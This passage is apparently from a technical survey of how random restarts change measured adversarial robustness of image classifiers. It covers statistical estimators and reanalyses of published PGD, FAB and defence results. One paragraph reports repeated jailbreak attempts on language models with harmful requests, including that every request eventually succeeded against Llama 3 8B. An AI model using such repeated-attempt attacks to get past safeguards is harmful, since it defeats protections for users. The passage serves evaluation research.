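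In practice pᵢ probably varies smoothly across inputs, with no clean division into groups. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the consequences for repeated attempts in general. If all values of pᵢ between 0 and 1 are equally common, the average survival rate is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^R\,dp = \frac{1}{R+1}$$

Suppose an attack's chance of success on a single run varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across inputs, and that runs are independent. The expected share of inputs that survive every run is then 50% after one run, 9% after ten and 1% after 100. Each input's chance of survival falls exponentially with the number of runs, but the average falls much more slowly because the hard inputs make up a growing share of the survivors.

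The decline is slower still if more inputs have a pᵢ near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of pᵢ near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, the surviving share eventually falls in proportion to R⁻ᵇ. Cutting that share to a tenth then takes ten times as many runs if b = 1, and 100 times as many if b = 1/2. Their data come from language models, so the values of b they measured need not apply to PGD on images. A classifier may also have inputs that no allowed change can break, and the surviving share cannot fall below the share of those inputs.

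### Scoring each input separately

Suppose two runs of an attack each break 40 of 100 inputs, so the model's accuracy is 60% under either run alone. If both runs break the same 40 inputs, the model still classifies 60 correctly under both. If they break entirely different inputs, it classifies only 20 correctly under both. The accuracy for each run is the same in either case, so the evaluator has to record which inputs each run broke.

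Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring whenever an evaluation combines attacks. Let f(a, x) be 1 if the model is still right after run a on input x, and 0 if it is wrong. The per-example worst case is the left side of this inequality:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_x \min_a f(a,x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{M}\sum_x f(a,x)$$

The right side is the accuracy after the most successful single run. Carlini and colleagues add that the two sides are often very close when the runs are different attacks, since the strongest attack tends to succeed on almost every input where the others succeed. With restarts of one attack, no run is consistently the strongest, so the gap can be large.

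In the example with four groups, averaging the accuracy of ten runs gives about 55.9%, the same as for a single run. Reporting only the run with the lowest accuracy gives about 53%, and that drop comes from luck alone. Counting an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly in all ten runs gives 41.2%.

Keeping only the highest-loss result for each input can also discard a successful attack, because the loss is sometimes higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. One run might end with a probability of 35% on the correct label and about 7% on each of nine wrong labels, so the model is right with a loss of 1.05. Another run might end with 45% on the correct label and 55% on one wrong label, which makes the model wrong with a loss of only 0.80. Checking the predicted label after every run avoids this problem.

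*Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, demonstrates per-example scoring on 20 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 4/255. The network starts with 95% accuracy, and a single PGD run reduces it to zero. Three more runs also give zero. The first run already left every image misclassified, so combining the runs could not lower accuracy further.

### Estimating the effect from recorded runs

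If an evaluator has already run an attack N times on each input and recorded the number of successes cᵢ, those records are enough to estimate accuracy for any smaller number of runs. Consider all the ways to choose R of the N runs. The share of those choices in which every run failed is

$$\hat{s}_i(R) = \binom{N-c_i}{R}\bigg/\binom{N}{R}$$

The estimated accuracy after R attack runs is the average, over the inputs, of each input's estimated chance of surviving R runs. For example, if 2 of 10 runs succeeded on an input, its estimated chance of surviving five runs is (8/10)(7/9)(6/8)(5/7)(4/6), or 22%.

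Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the complementary formula, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), to estimate how often at least one of k programs written by a model works. They generated 200 programs for each of 164 problems and estimated success for up to 100 attempts. Binomial coefficients are very large at that size, so they multiplied the terms one by one, as in the calculation above.

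The estimate is unbiased, or correct on average, because any set of R runs fails completely with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴿ, and averaging over sets doesn't change the expected value. The more obvious method, which uses the observed success rate to calculate (1 − cᵢ/N)ᴿ, is biased. It overstates accuracy and understates the effect of restarts. For an input with pᵢ = 0.2, the true chance of surviving five runs is 32.8%, but with ten recorded runs this method gives 40.6% on average.

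*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the formula assumes independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large compared with k. If R equals N, the formula gives 1 for an input that never broke and 0 for any other, which is the ordinary any-run rule. This estimate is still unbiased, but a single lucky run can change it. The steps of one PGD run can't be treated as separate attempts, because each step starts where the last one ended and so isn't independent of it.

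The number of inputs that broke in exactly one of the N runs helps in judging whether to do more runs. According to the formula, the drop in accuracy from N − 1 runs to N is the share of such inputs divided by N. In the first example, after 100 runs, an average of 3.7 inputs have broken exactly once and another 3.7 breakable inputs have not broken at all. If several inputs broke only once, there are probably other breakable inputs that no run has broken yet.

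This estimator requires all N runs on every input, but most evaluators stop attacking an input as soon as one run succeeds. If they record which run succeeded on each input, they can still plot accuracy after each run, but the plot will depend on which runs happened to draw the successful starts.

The formula can't estimate accuracy for more than N runs. To extrapolate further, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the measured success rates, including the number of items with no successes. For adversarial attacks this requires a strong assumption, because N failures look the same whether pᵢ is zero or far below 1/N.

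### What repeated failure rules out

After R failures on an input, large values of pᵢ are implausible. Medical researchers face the same problem when none of the patients in a trial has a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact upper limit, which for 95% confidence is the solution of (1 − p)ᴿ = 0.05:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/R} \approx \frac{3}{R}$$

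The 3 in the rule of three is −ln(0.05), about 2.996, rounded up. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this approximation for samples larger than 30 and warns that zero observed events doesn't mean zero risk.

If ten runs all fail on an input, the 95% upper confidence limit on pᵢ, the chance that a single run succeeds, is 26%. The limit falls to 3% after 100 failed runs and 0.3% after 1,000. Carlini and colleagues report that prior work found at least ten random starting points effective. Ten runs are enough to break most inputs that break easily, but all ten will fail 60% of the time on an input with pᵢ = 5%.

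The limit holds for each input separately, not for all the survivors together. If 1,000 inputs each have a pᵢ of just under 3%, about 50 will survive 100 runs. Someone who looks only at those 50 can't be 95% confident that every one has a smaller pᵢ.

Mądry and colleagues found no outliers in 100,000 runs per image, so for each of those images, the starting points that lead to an outlier probably make up less than 0.003% of the region. Even a limit this low doesn't show that an input is robust, because a different attack might still reach an outlier easily.

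### Models with random outputs

If a model adds fresh random noise to each input, the any-run rule also counts errors caused by the noise alone. For example, if the model labels an image correctly 99% of the time, submitting the unaltered image 100 times has a 63% chance of producing at least one error.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "nag factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after children who keep asking until they get what they want. They tested it on randomised smoothing for CIFAR-10, comparing the usual version, which draws new noise for every prediction, with a fixed version that reuses the same noise. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of every test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. More attack attempts lowered the usual version's accuracy but did not change the fixed version's.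 The usual version was also less robust at every vote size they tested, including the 100 copies per vote that the original defence used.

Voting over noisy copies of an image removes most chance errors on clear images but not on ambiguous ones. With two possible labels and 100 copies per vote, the right label fails to win a majority less than once in 40,000 votes if each copy has a 70% chance of being labeled correctly, but in more than a third of votes if that chance is only 52%.

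Whether chance errors should count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A real attacker who can freely resubmit an image will benefit from them, and Lucas and colleagues treat the effect as a genuine weakness of random defences. But chance errors don't show that the attack has found a more harmful change within ε, which is what restarts are supposed to measure. A sensible compromise is to retest each apparently successful image with many fresh draws of noise and report how often the model misclassifies it.

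Fixing the noise removes the chance errors. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* tests a defence that takes a vote over 100 random noise vectors. With the vectors fixed, increasing PGD from one run to ten lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 54.61% to 54.57%, measured without rejecting uncertain images. Using more noise vectors per prediction instead makes the vote steadier but does not remove all the randomness.

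*ME-Net* (2019) applies the any-run rule to a defence that randomly masks pixels and then reconstructs the image. More restarts reduced the defence's accuracy by a few points. Because the masks are random, the drop could include chance errors as well as the effect of better attacks. An adversarially trained network without the random masks also lost accuracy, from 43.8% to 41.9% across the three restart settings at one step size, so better search could plausibly account for much of the drop.

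Fixing the noise can also change the result of a single attack. Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Measured accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two patterns used in turn, and 88% with either three patterns or fresh noise. Accuracy may be lower with one pattern partly because the noise no longer changes the gradient between steps, which makes the attack easier. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend first checking that the attack succeeds with the randomness fixed, then restoring it gradually. They also advise averaging each step over several random draws to find a change that works for most of them.

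### Repeated attempts on language models

Text has no natural ε, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, but researchers can still count repeated attempts as they do for images. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed 2024 attacks on language models that used 159 harmful requests, counting a request as successful if any of k attempts got through. The chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially for each request, but for most models the average fell more slowly, because a few requests had very low success rates. Against Llama 3 8B, however, every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. As with images, the average success rate for a single attempt doesn't determine how much repeated attempts help. If each request has a 1% chance per attempt, about 63% succeed within 100 attempts. If one request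 in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, the average success rate is also 1% for a single attempt, but more attempts don't raise it.

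## How much have restarts changed published results?

In published experiments, restarts have lowered measured accuracy by between a fraction of a percentage point and 34 points. The largest drops are in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, which tests three defences that Kannan and colleagues proposed: adversarial logit pairing, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. Logit squeezing penalises large raw scores. Both it and clean logit pairing take little compute because they need no attacks during training.

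Kannan and colleagues had not released any networks trained with the two low-compute methods, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images from each of three datasets.

### Tuning and restarts on MNIST

On MNIST, the default PGD attack took 40 steps of 2.55/255 at ε = 76.5/255, or 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. Mosbach and colleagues varied the step size and the number of steps to find a stronger attack, and chose 200 steps of 50/255. They then repeated the tuned attack from 10,000 random starting points. They report accuracy at each stage, which separates the effect of tuning from the effect of restarts.

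In the table, AT is adversarial training and ALP is adversarial logit pairing. "Half AT" means half the training images were attacked and half were clean.

| Training | Default attack, 1 run | Tuned attack, 1 run | Tuned attack, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| ALP without AT | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Half AT | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
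| Half AT + ALP | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| AT | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| AT + ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

For logit squeezing, tuning lowered accuracy by 31.6 points and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. For clean logit pairing, the drops were 33.3 and 25.0 points. A carefully tuned attack run only once would have put logit squeezing's accuracy at 39%, when its true accuracy under attack on these images is at most 5%.

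Restarts also affected the adversarially trained networks. Tuning lowered the AT network's accuracy by 2.5 points, and restarts lowered it by another 4.7, raising its error from 7.3% to 12.0%. An ordinary network was already at 0% accuracy after one run of the default attack, so restarts could not lower it further.

The share of the drop attributed to restarts depends on the order of the stages. Mosbach and colleagues tuned the attack before adding restarts, and they don't report 10,000 runs of the default attack. If they had added restarts first, some of the drop attributed to tuning in the table might have been attributed to restarts.

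Results from a gradient-free attack had already suggested that PGD's default settings were too weak. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs at random nearby points, reduced the logit-squeezing network's accuracy to 54.1% in a single run, compared with 70.6% under default PGD. It also beat default PGD on every other defended network in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests. White-box attacks should do better than gradient-free ones, so default PGD failed a basic check. After tuning, a single PGD run passed this check on the logit-squeezing network, but the accuracy it measured, 39.0%, was still 34 points too high. Passing the check therefore did not show that the attack had enough restarts.

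### CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Tuning the attack mattered much more than adding restarts on CIFAR-10 and for most networks on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Both tests used ε = 16/255. The default attack took ten steps of 2/255, too few to cross the permitted interval, while the tuned attack took 400 steps of 4/255. On Tiny ImageNet, each attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label.

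| Dataset | Training | Default attack, 1 run | Tuned attack, 1 run | Tuned attack, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ALP without AT | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AT + ALP | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
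| Tiny ImageNet | ALP, network released by Kannan and colleagues | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half AT | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AT | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | AT + ALP | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing has the highest accuracy under the default attack, 11 points above adversarial training, but it falls below adversarial training once the attack is tuned, even without restarts. The network that Kannan and colleagues released for Tiny ImageNet also has the highest accuracy under the default attack. Tuning lowered its accuracy by 21.8 points and restarts by 6.4. Extra steps had also caused most of the accuracy loss in their full-ImageNet network.

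Restarts lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks more on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, by 3.2 points for AT and 4.1 for half AT. Some of this drop could come from a change of target, if each restart also chose a new target label. Mosbach and colleagues repeated the test with a target that stays the same across restarts, the label to which the network gives the lowest probability on the unaltered image. The drops were larger, with AT falling from 27.8% to 21.8% and half AT from 22.6% to 13.3%. Adversarial training therefore doesn't guarantee that one run is enough, at least for targeted attacks. A particular wrong label is probably harder to reach than just any wrong label, so the result of a targeted attack may depend more on the starting point.

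### A ranking that reversed

Restarts reversed the ranking of two networks in the MNIST table. After one run of the tuned attack, AT + ALP had higher accuracy than AT (93.8% versus 92.7%), but after 10,000 runs it had lower accuracy (85.7% versus 88.0%). Logit pairing therefore seems to improve adversarial training slightly when judged by a single run, but to make it worse when judged by the stronger attack.

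Neither gap is large for a test on 1,000 images. If we treat the two results as independent, the lead of 1.1 points, or 11 images, is about one standard error, and the later deficit of 2.3 points is about one and a half. The comparison is more precise if both networks were tested on the same images. After all the restarts, AT + ALP got 143 images wrong and AT got 120 wrong. If both networks got at least 70 of the same images wrong, the deficit would be more than two standard errors.

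Restarts broke 81 additional images for AT + ALP and 47 for AT. Even if we treat these counts as independent, the difference of 34 is about three standard errors. So we can be fairly confident that a single run overstated the accuracy of AT + ALP by more than that of AT, though it's less certain which network is more robust.

This comparison uses only one network per training method, and training each again from a different random start could change the result. The order also didn't reverse for half AT, where the network with logit pairing led by 95.3% to 93.1% after one run and by 89.9% to 88.2% after 10,000. On CIFAR-10, AT + ALP went from five images ahead of AT to three behind, which is too small a change to mean anything.

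Mosbach and colleagues conclude that adversarial logit pairing may add some robustness, but much less than Kannan and colleagues claimed. The reversal means that using too few restarts can raise some networks' measured accuracy more than others' and change their ranking.

### Small drops on CIFAR-10

The effect of restarts can also be tiny. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with TRADES on the usual 50,000 labelled images and 500,000 extra images that another network had labelled. They then attacked it at ε = 8/255 with 40 steps of 0.01 and changed only the number of runs:

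| Runs | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62.7% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 8 | 62.4% |
| 14 | 62.3% |
| 20 | 62.3% |

Increasing the number of runs from two to 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Accuracy was 62.5% after five runs, and half of the drop came after that. Repeating the same attack on the same network changed the result by only about 0.05 points, so the overall decline is probably real.

The step size and the number of steps mattered slightly more. With five runs per setting, accuracy ranged from 63.4% with 20 steps of 0.005 to 62.5% with 40 steps of 0.01. Carmon and colleagues counted an image as broken if the network misclassified it at any step of any run, even if later steps made the classification correct again.

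Carmon and colleagues also warn that many more restarts could lower accuracy further. For example, the accuracy of the adversarially trained network from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* fell from 57.2% to 52.9% when Mosbach added 1,000 restarts. Carmon and colleagues ran their own attack five times on the same network and got 57.7%. Their attack was slightly weaker than a standard 20-step attack, which lowered accuracy to 57.4%, probably because they had tuned their settings on a different network.

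That drop may not be due to restarts alone. Mosbach used only 1,000 test images, and the paper doesn't give his step size. If he tuned it, as he had for the logit-pairing networks, some of the drop would come from tuning.

The main claim of the pre-training paper still held under the stronger attack. The pre-trained network's accuracy under that attack was 52.9%, which is 7.1 points higher than the 45.8% that adversarial training without pre-training had under a weaker attack. The stronger attack would probably have lowered the 45.8% too, so the benefit of pre-training is probably larger than 7.1 points. The paper notes that using many steps was standard in 2019, but using random restarts was not yet.

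### Restarts compared with a better search

Changing how an attack searches can change its results more than adding a few restarts. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) compares Auto-PGD with a new attack, ACG, on 64 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. ACG adds a multiple of its previous search direction to the current gradient, then steps in the direction given by the sign of the sum. Both attacks took 100 steps per run.

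With the same number of runs, ACG succeeded on more images than Auto-PGD for 63 of the 64 networks. For three quarters of the networks, one run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD, so changing the search direction helped at least as much as four extra runs.

This is probably because ACG moves farther between steps. The highest-scoring wrong label also changes more often during a run, so ACG tries several ways of fooling the network where Auto-PGD might try only one. Restarts provide the same kind of variety by starting the search in different places.

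*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReACG, a version of ACG that moves even farther between steps. In single runs from the original image on 30 strong defences for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, ReACG usually gave accuracies 0.4 to 0.9 points lower than Auto-PGD's. That reduction is at least as large as the one Carmon and colleagues got by going from two runs to 20, although on different networks.

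Yamamura and colleagues also varied the number of random restarts. Measured accuracy fell as restarts increased under both ACG and ReACG, and it stayed lower under ReACG. The number of steps, however, did change which attack was stronger on the CIFAR networks, where ReACG was ahead up to about 200 steps and ACG was ahead from 400 steps onwards.

### Where restarts matter most

Comparing drops in percentage points can be misleading, because a network with 7% accuracy can't lose more than seven points. It helps to ask what share of the images that survived the first attack were broken by the additional runs:

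| Network | Runs | Measured accuracy | Share of survivors broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 1 to 10,000 | 39.0% to 5.0% | 87% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 1 to 10,000 | 29.1% to 4.1% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 1 to 100 | 7.0% to 1.7% | 76% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released ALP network | 1 to 100 | 10.0% to 3.6% | 64% |
| Tiny ImageNet, half AT | 1 to 100 | 13.5% to 9.4% | 30% |
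| Tiny ImageNet, AT | 1 to 100 | 19.5% to 16.3% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, AT | 1 to 100 | 7.6% to 6.7% | 12% |
| MNIST, AT | 1 to 10,000 | 92.7% to 88.0% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 2 to 20 | 62.7% to 62.3% | 0.6% |

Restarts eliminated most of the survivors for the logit-regularised networks and a minority for the adversarially trained ones. The 5.3-point drop for logit squeezing on CIFAR-10 was three quarters of the survivors, while the similar 4.7-point drop for AT on MNIST was a twentieth. The number of runs differs between rows, so small differences in the last column don't mean much.

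The usual explanation is that restarts matter most when the loss surface has many local peaks. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around eight test images for several networks. The clean-logit-pairing network on MNIST had many local peaks, and the logit-squeezing network on CIFAR-10 had them around some images. The surfaces for ALP without AT on CIFAR-10 looked easier for a gradient attack to climb, and 100 runs lowered that network's accuracy by only one percentage point.

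Without these plots, the explanation would be circular, because we would be calling a loss surface distorted only because restarts lowered accuracy. But each plot shows only two random directions, out of 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image. It is well supported that restarts work best on distorted surfaces in these networks, but there is less support for using a few plots to predict how many restarts a new defence will need.

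### SPROUT as a test of the pattern

A network isn't necessarily robust just because restarts barely change its accuracy. In *Self-Progressing Robust Training*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced SPROUT, a defence that trains without attacks. It adds Gaussian noise to the images, blends pairs of images and their labels, and learns how to spread some of each label's probability over the other classes. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of network, at ε = 0.03 (just under 8/255), using attack steps of ε/5.

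| Network and training | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 100 steps, 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, SPROUT | 62.24% | 58.93% | 57.90% | 58.08% |
| VGG-16, AT | 36.63% | 36.29% | 36.01% | 36.80% |
| Wide ResNet, SPROUT | 66.23% | 64.58% | 64.30% | 64.32% |
| Wide ResNet, AT | 45.91% | 45.32% | 45.02% | 44.98% |

Ten restarts lowered SPROUT's accuracy by 0.85 points on VGG-16 and 0.26 points on the Wide ResNet. Cheng and colleagues also plotted SPROUT's loss surface and found it smoother than those of networks trained with AT or TRADES. These small drops fit the pattern that restarts do little on a smooth surface.

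One entry casts some doubt on the restart figures. For VGG-16 with adversarial training, accuracy rises from 36.29% with one run to 36.80% with ten restarts. If an image counts as broken whenever any run breaks it, extra restarts should not raise accuracy. The entry may be a misprint, or the scoring may have been different, but a misprint seems more likely because accuracy fell in the other five comparisons.

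Adding steps lowered accuracy more than adding restarts. On VGG-16, going from 20 steps to 100 lowered SPROUT's accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 0.3 for adversarial training. Doubling the steps to 200 lowered SPROUT's accuracy by another point. Ten restarts lowered it slightly less and took five times as much computation. The attack had not clearly converged on this network, so restarts may have had a small effect partly because every run stopped too early.

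Tests of SPROUT's separate components also support this. When Cheng and colleagues trained VGG-16 with only the learned label spreading, accuracy was 29.64% after 20 attack steps but 9.77% after 100, so that component seems mainly to slow the attack down. Adding Gaussian noise raised accuracy to 55.27% after 20 steps and 53.79% after 100. Slow progress by the attack over this range of steps therefore can't explain most of SPROUT's measured accuracy.

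Cheng and colleagues also checked for gradient masking by computing adversarial perturbations on ordinary networks and testing them on SPROUT. These transferred attacks left accuracy at 86.28% on VGG-16 and 89.1% on the Wide ResNet. White-box PGD lowered accuracy much more, as it should if gradients aren't masked. But this check is easy to pass, because perturbations computed on an undefended network often work poorly on a defended one. The adversarially trained networks also kept about 79% and 86% accuracy under the same test.

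All ten restarts used the same step size and loss function. If either keeps PGD from finding adversarial examples, new starting points may not help. Restarts only test whether the result depends on where the search begins. To find out whether SPROUT's 58% and 64% are close to its true robust accuracy, an evaluator would also need to change the loss or target each wrong label in turn.

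## How do restarts change the whole curve?

Restarts leave the clean end of the curve fixed, lower the middle, and usually change little at large ε, where one run already breaks almost every input. This happens because pᵢ, the chance that a single run breaks input i, depends on ε. By the formula for R runs, the expected drop in accuracy from one run to R runs is

$$D_R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[(1-p_i(\varepsilon)) - (1-p_i(\varepsilon))^R\Big]$$

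The bracket is the chance that an input survives the first run but not all R. It is zero for inputs that no run can break (p = 0) and for inputs that every run breaks (p = 1). In between it has a single peak, at p = 1 − R^(−1/(R−1)):

| Runs | p at the peak | Chance of breaking only after the first run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 25.0% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 69.7% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 94.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 99.9% |

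Running the attack ten times raises its success rate most on inputs that a single run breaks about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 runs, the largest gain is on inputs that a single run breaks about one time in a thousand.

At ε = 0, the probability p that a single run succeeds is 0 or 1 for every input, so restarts have no effect. As ε grows, a correctly classified input keeps p = 0 until ε passes its true distance to the nearest adversarial example. After that, p is usually positive and tends to rise, because adversarial examples fill more of the permitted region. Restarts can matter for that input only between its true distance and the ε at which every run succeeds.

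Suppose an input's p rises linearly from 0 at the true distance d to 1 at d + w. The area under its survival curve after R runs is then d + w/(R+1), so R runs overstate the distance by w/(R+1) on average. If w is 2/255, the average overstatement is 1/255 for one run, 0.18/255 for ten runs and 0.02/255 for 100 runs. The ten-run curve is therefore about 0.82/255 to the left of the one-run curve. This shift lowers accuracy by about 6.5 points where the curve falls eight points per 1/255, and has no effect where the curve is flat.

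Carrying successes forward from smaller ε has a similar effect to adding restarts. If an attack has a p = 0.05 chance of succeeding on an input at each of five neighbouring grid points, the input has a 77% chance of surviving all five, compared with 95% for a single attack. So a finer grid can lower the right-hand part of the curve even when the number of restarts at each ε stays the same.

### Measured restart curves

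*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* lists accuracy under PGD and FAB at five values of ε, after 1, 10 and 100 starts. The table shows the PGD results under ℓ∞ for two MNIST networks, one adversarially trained against ℓ2 changes and the other against ℓ∞ changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Network | ε | 1 start | 100 starts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
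| ℓ2-trained | 0.05 | 96.4% | 96.3% | 0.1 |
| ℓ2-trained | 0.10 | 90.7% | 90.2% | 0.5 |
| ℓ2-trained | 0.15 | 74.6% | 72.4% | 2.2 |
| ℓ2-trained | 0.20 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 9.7 |
| ℓ2-trained | 0.25 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1.6 |
| ℓ∞-trained | 0.20 | 95.0% | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| ℓ∞-trained | 0.25 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 |
| ℓ∞-trained | 0.30 | 91.3% | 87.6% | 3.7 |
| ℓ∞-trained | 0.325 | 74.9% | 64.7% | 10.2 |
| ℓ∞-trained | 0.35 | 32.1% | 13.8% | 18.3 |

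The ℓ2-trained network follows the expected pattern, with small drops at both ends and a large one at ε = 0.20. The steepness of its curve explains only part of this pattern, because the curve is about 1.3 times as steep around 0.20 as around 0.15, but the drop is more than four times as large. Dividing each drop by the local slope gives a leftward shift of about 0.002 at ε = 0.10, 0.004 at 0.15 and 0.013 at 0.20. The range of ε over which starting points matter therefore seems to widen as ε grows.

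For the ℓ∞-trained network, the drop in accuracy from restarts is still growing at the largest ε in the table. Using 100 starts lowers accuracy by 3.7 points at ε = 0.30, the usual value for MNIST, and by 18.3 points at ε = 0.35. Someone who tested only at 0.30 might therefore conclude that restarts hardly matter for this network.

Restarts barely change other curves. On the ℓ∞-trained Restricted ImageNet network, going from one PGD start to ten under ℓ∞ made no difference at four of the five ε and broke one more image out of 500 at the fifth. On the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, 100 starts lowered accuracy by 0.9 points at 8/255 and by 3.4 points, to 22.4%, at 10/255. A single start of FAB gave 15.4% at 10/255. Matyasko and Chau, who tuned PGD's step size and loss at each ε, got 14.0% with 100 restarts on what appears to be the same network. Most of the error in the first PGD curve at 10/255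 therefore came from the attack's settings, which restarts didn't change.

The formula above doesn't apply to FAB, because each of its restarts depends on earlier results. But any improvement in the distance that FAB records for an image carries over to the whole curve. The largest improvements came on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network under ℓ1:

| ℓ1 ε | FAB, 1 start | FAB, 10 starts | FAB, 100 starts |
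|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 88.0% | 74.3% | 56.9% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 39.4% | 17.6% |
| 7.5 | 66.1% | 19.8% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 49.3% | 11.9% | 2.4% |
| 12.5 | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.5% |

The drop in accuracy reaches 61 points at ε = 5 and 7.5, compared with the 34 points that restarts took off the logit-squeezing network's accuracy. The logit-squeezing result comes from attacks at a single ε, and this one comes from attacks in a norm that the network's training didn't cover.

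### Crossings that restarts create or remove

Restarts can change where two models' curves cross if they lower the curves by different amounts. Suppose that on a model called Smooth, one PGD run breaks every input that PGD can break, so restarts make no difference. On a second model, Bumpy, many inputs break only from some starting points. At ε = 4/255, for example, 50 of Bumpy's 100 inputs never break, ten break with probability p = 0.05 per run, ten break with p = 0.2, and the other 30 are always wrong. The remaining rows use similar mixtures, with fresh runs at each ε.

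| ε (units of 1/255) | Smooth | Bumpy, 1 run | Bumpy, 10 runs | Bumpy, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 83.6% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| 4 | 60% | 67.5% | 57.1% | 50.1% |
| 6 | 40% | 46.5% | 32.6% | 25.1% |
| 8 | 20% | 22.8% | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With one run, Bumpy is more accurate at every ε from 2/255 to 8/255. With ten runs, the curves cross between 2/255 and 4/255, and with 100 runs, Smooth is more accurate at every ε from 2/255 to 8/255. If we join the points with straight lines, the area under Smooth's curve is 4.9/255, while the area under Bumpy's falls from 5.3/255 with one run to 4.6/255 with ten and 4.1/255 with 100. So the models' ranking by area also depends on the number of runs.

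Restarts removed a real crossing in the experiments of Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. They attacked two adversarially trained MNIST networks under ℓ2, using PGD with either one start or 10,000:

| ℓ2 ε | ℓ2-trained, 1 start | ℓ∞-trained, 1 start | ℓ2-trained, 10,000 starts | ℓ∞-trained, 10,000 starts |
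|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | 92.4% | 93.0% | 87.8% |
| 1.5 | 83.8% | 88.6% | 83.4% | 74.8% |
| 2 | 69.8% | 81.2% | 67.2% | 53.6% |
| 2.5 | 46.8% | 75.8% | 36.6% | 24.8% |
| 3 | 19.2% | 65.8% | 9.6% | 6.4% |

After one start, the ℓ∞-trained network is slightly behind at ε = 1 and then leads by a growing margin, up to 46.6 points at ε = 3. After 10,000 starts, it is behind at all five values of ε. With 500 images, sampling error could explain the final 3.2-point gap at ε = 3, but not the loss of the 46.6-point lead. Mosbach and colleagues found a reversal at a single ε, but it involved gaps of only one or two points on 1,000 images.

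*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* found that restarts left the order of the models unchanged. Differential attention computes two attention maps, which weight the parts of an input, and subtracts one from the other to suppress irrelevant parts. The main experiments reported average success over several PGD runs. The restart test counted an attack as successful if any of three random starts worked, so the difference between these two success rates is the quantity in the formula, with R = 3. Using three starts raised attack success on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and COCO, a set of everyday photographs. The models with differential attention remained at least as vulnerable as the standard ones at every budget, except for an effect of depth that also persisted.

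This is fairly weak evidence that restarts preserve rankings in general. Most of these networks had no adversarial training, and restarts often add little against such networks. The restart test also didn't cover a case in the study where two curves cross. On Tiny ImageNet, the differential model had the higher attack success rate at 1/255 (28.2% against 23.1%), but the lower one at 4/255 (63.2% against 64.9%). The gap at 4/255 is small enough that unequal gains from restarts could close it.

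### How far is the curve from the truth?

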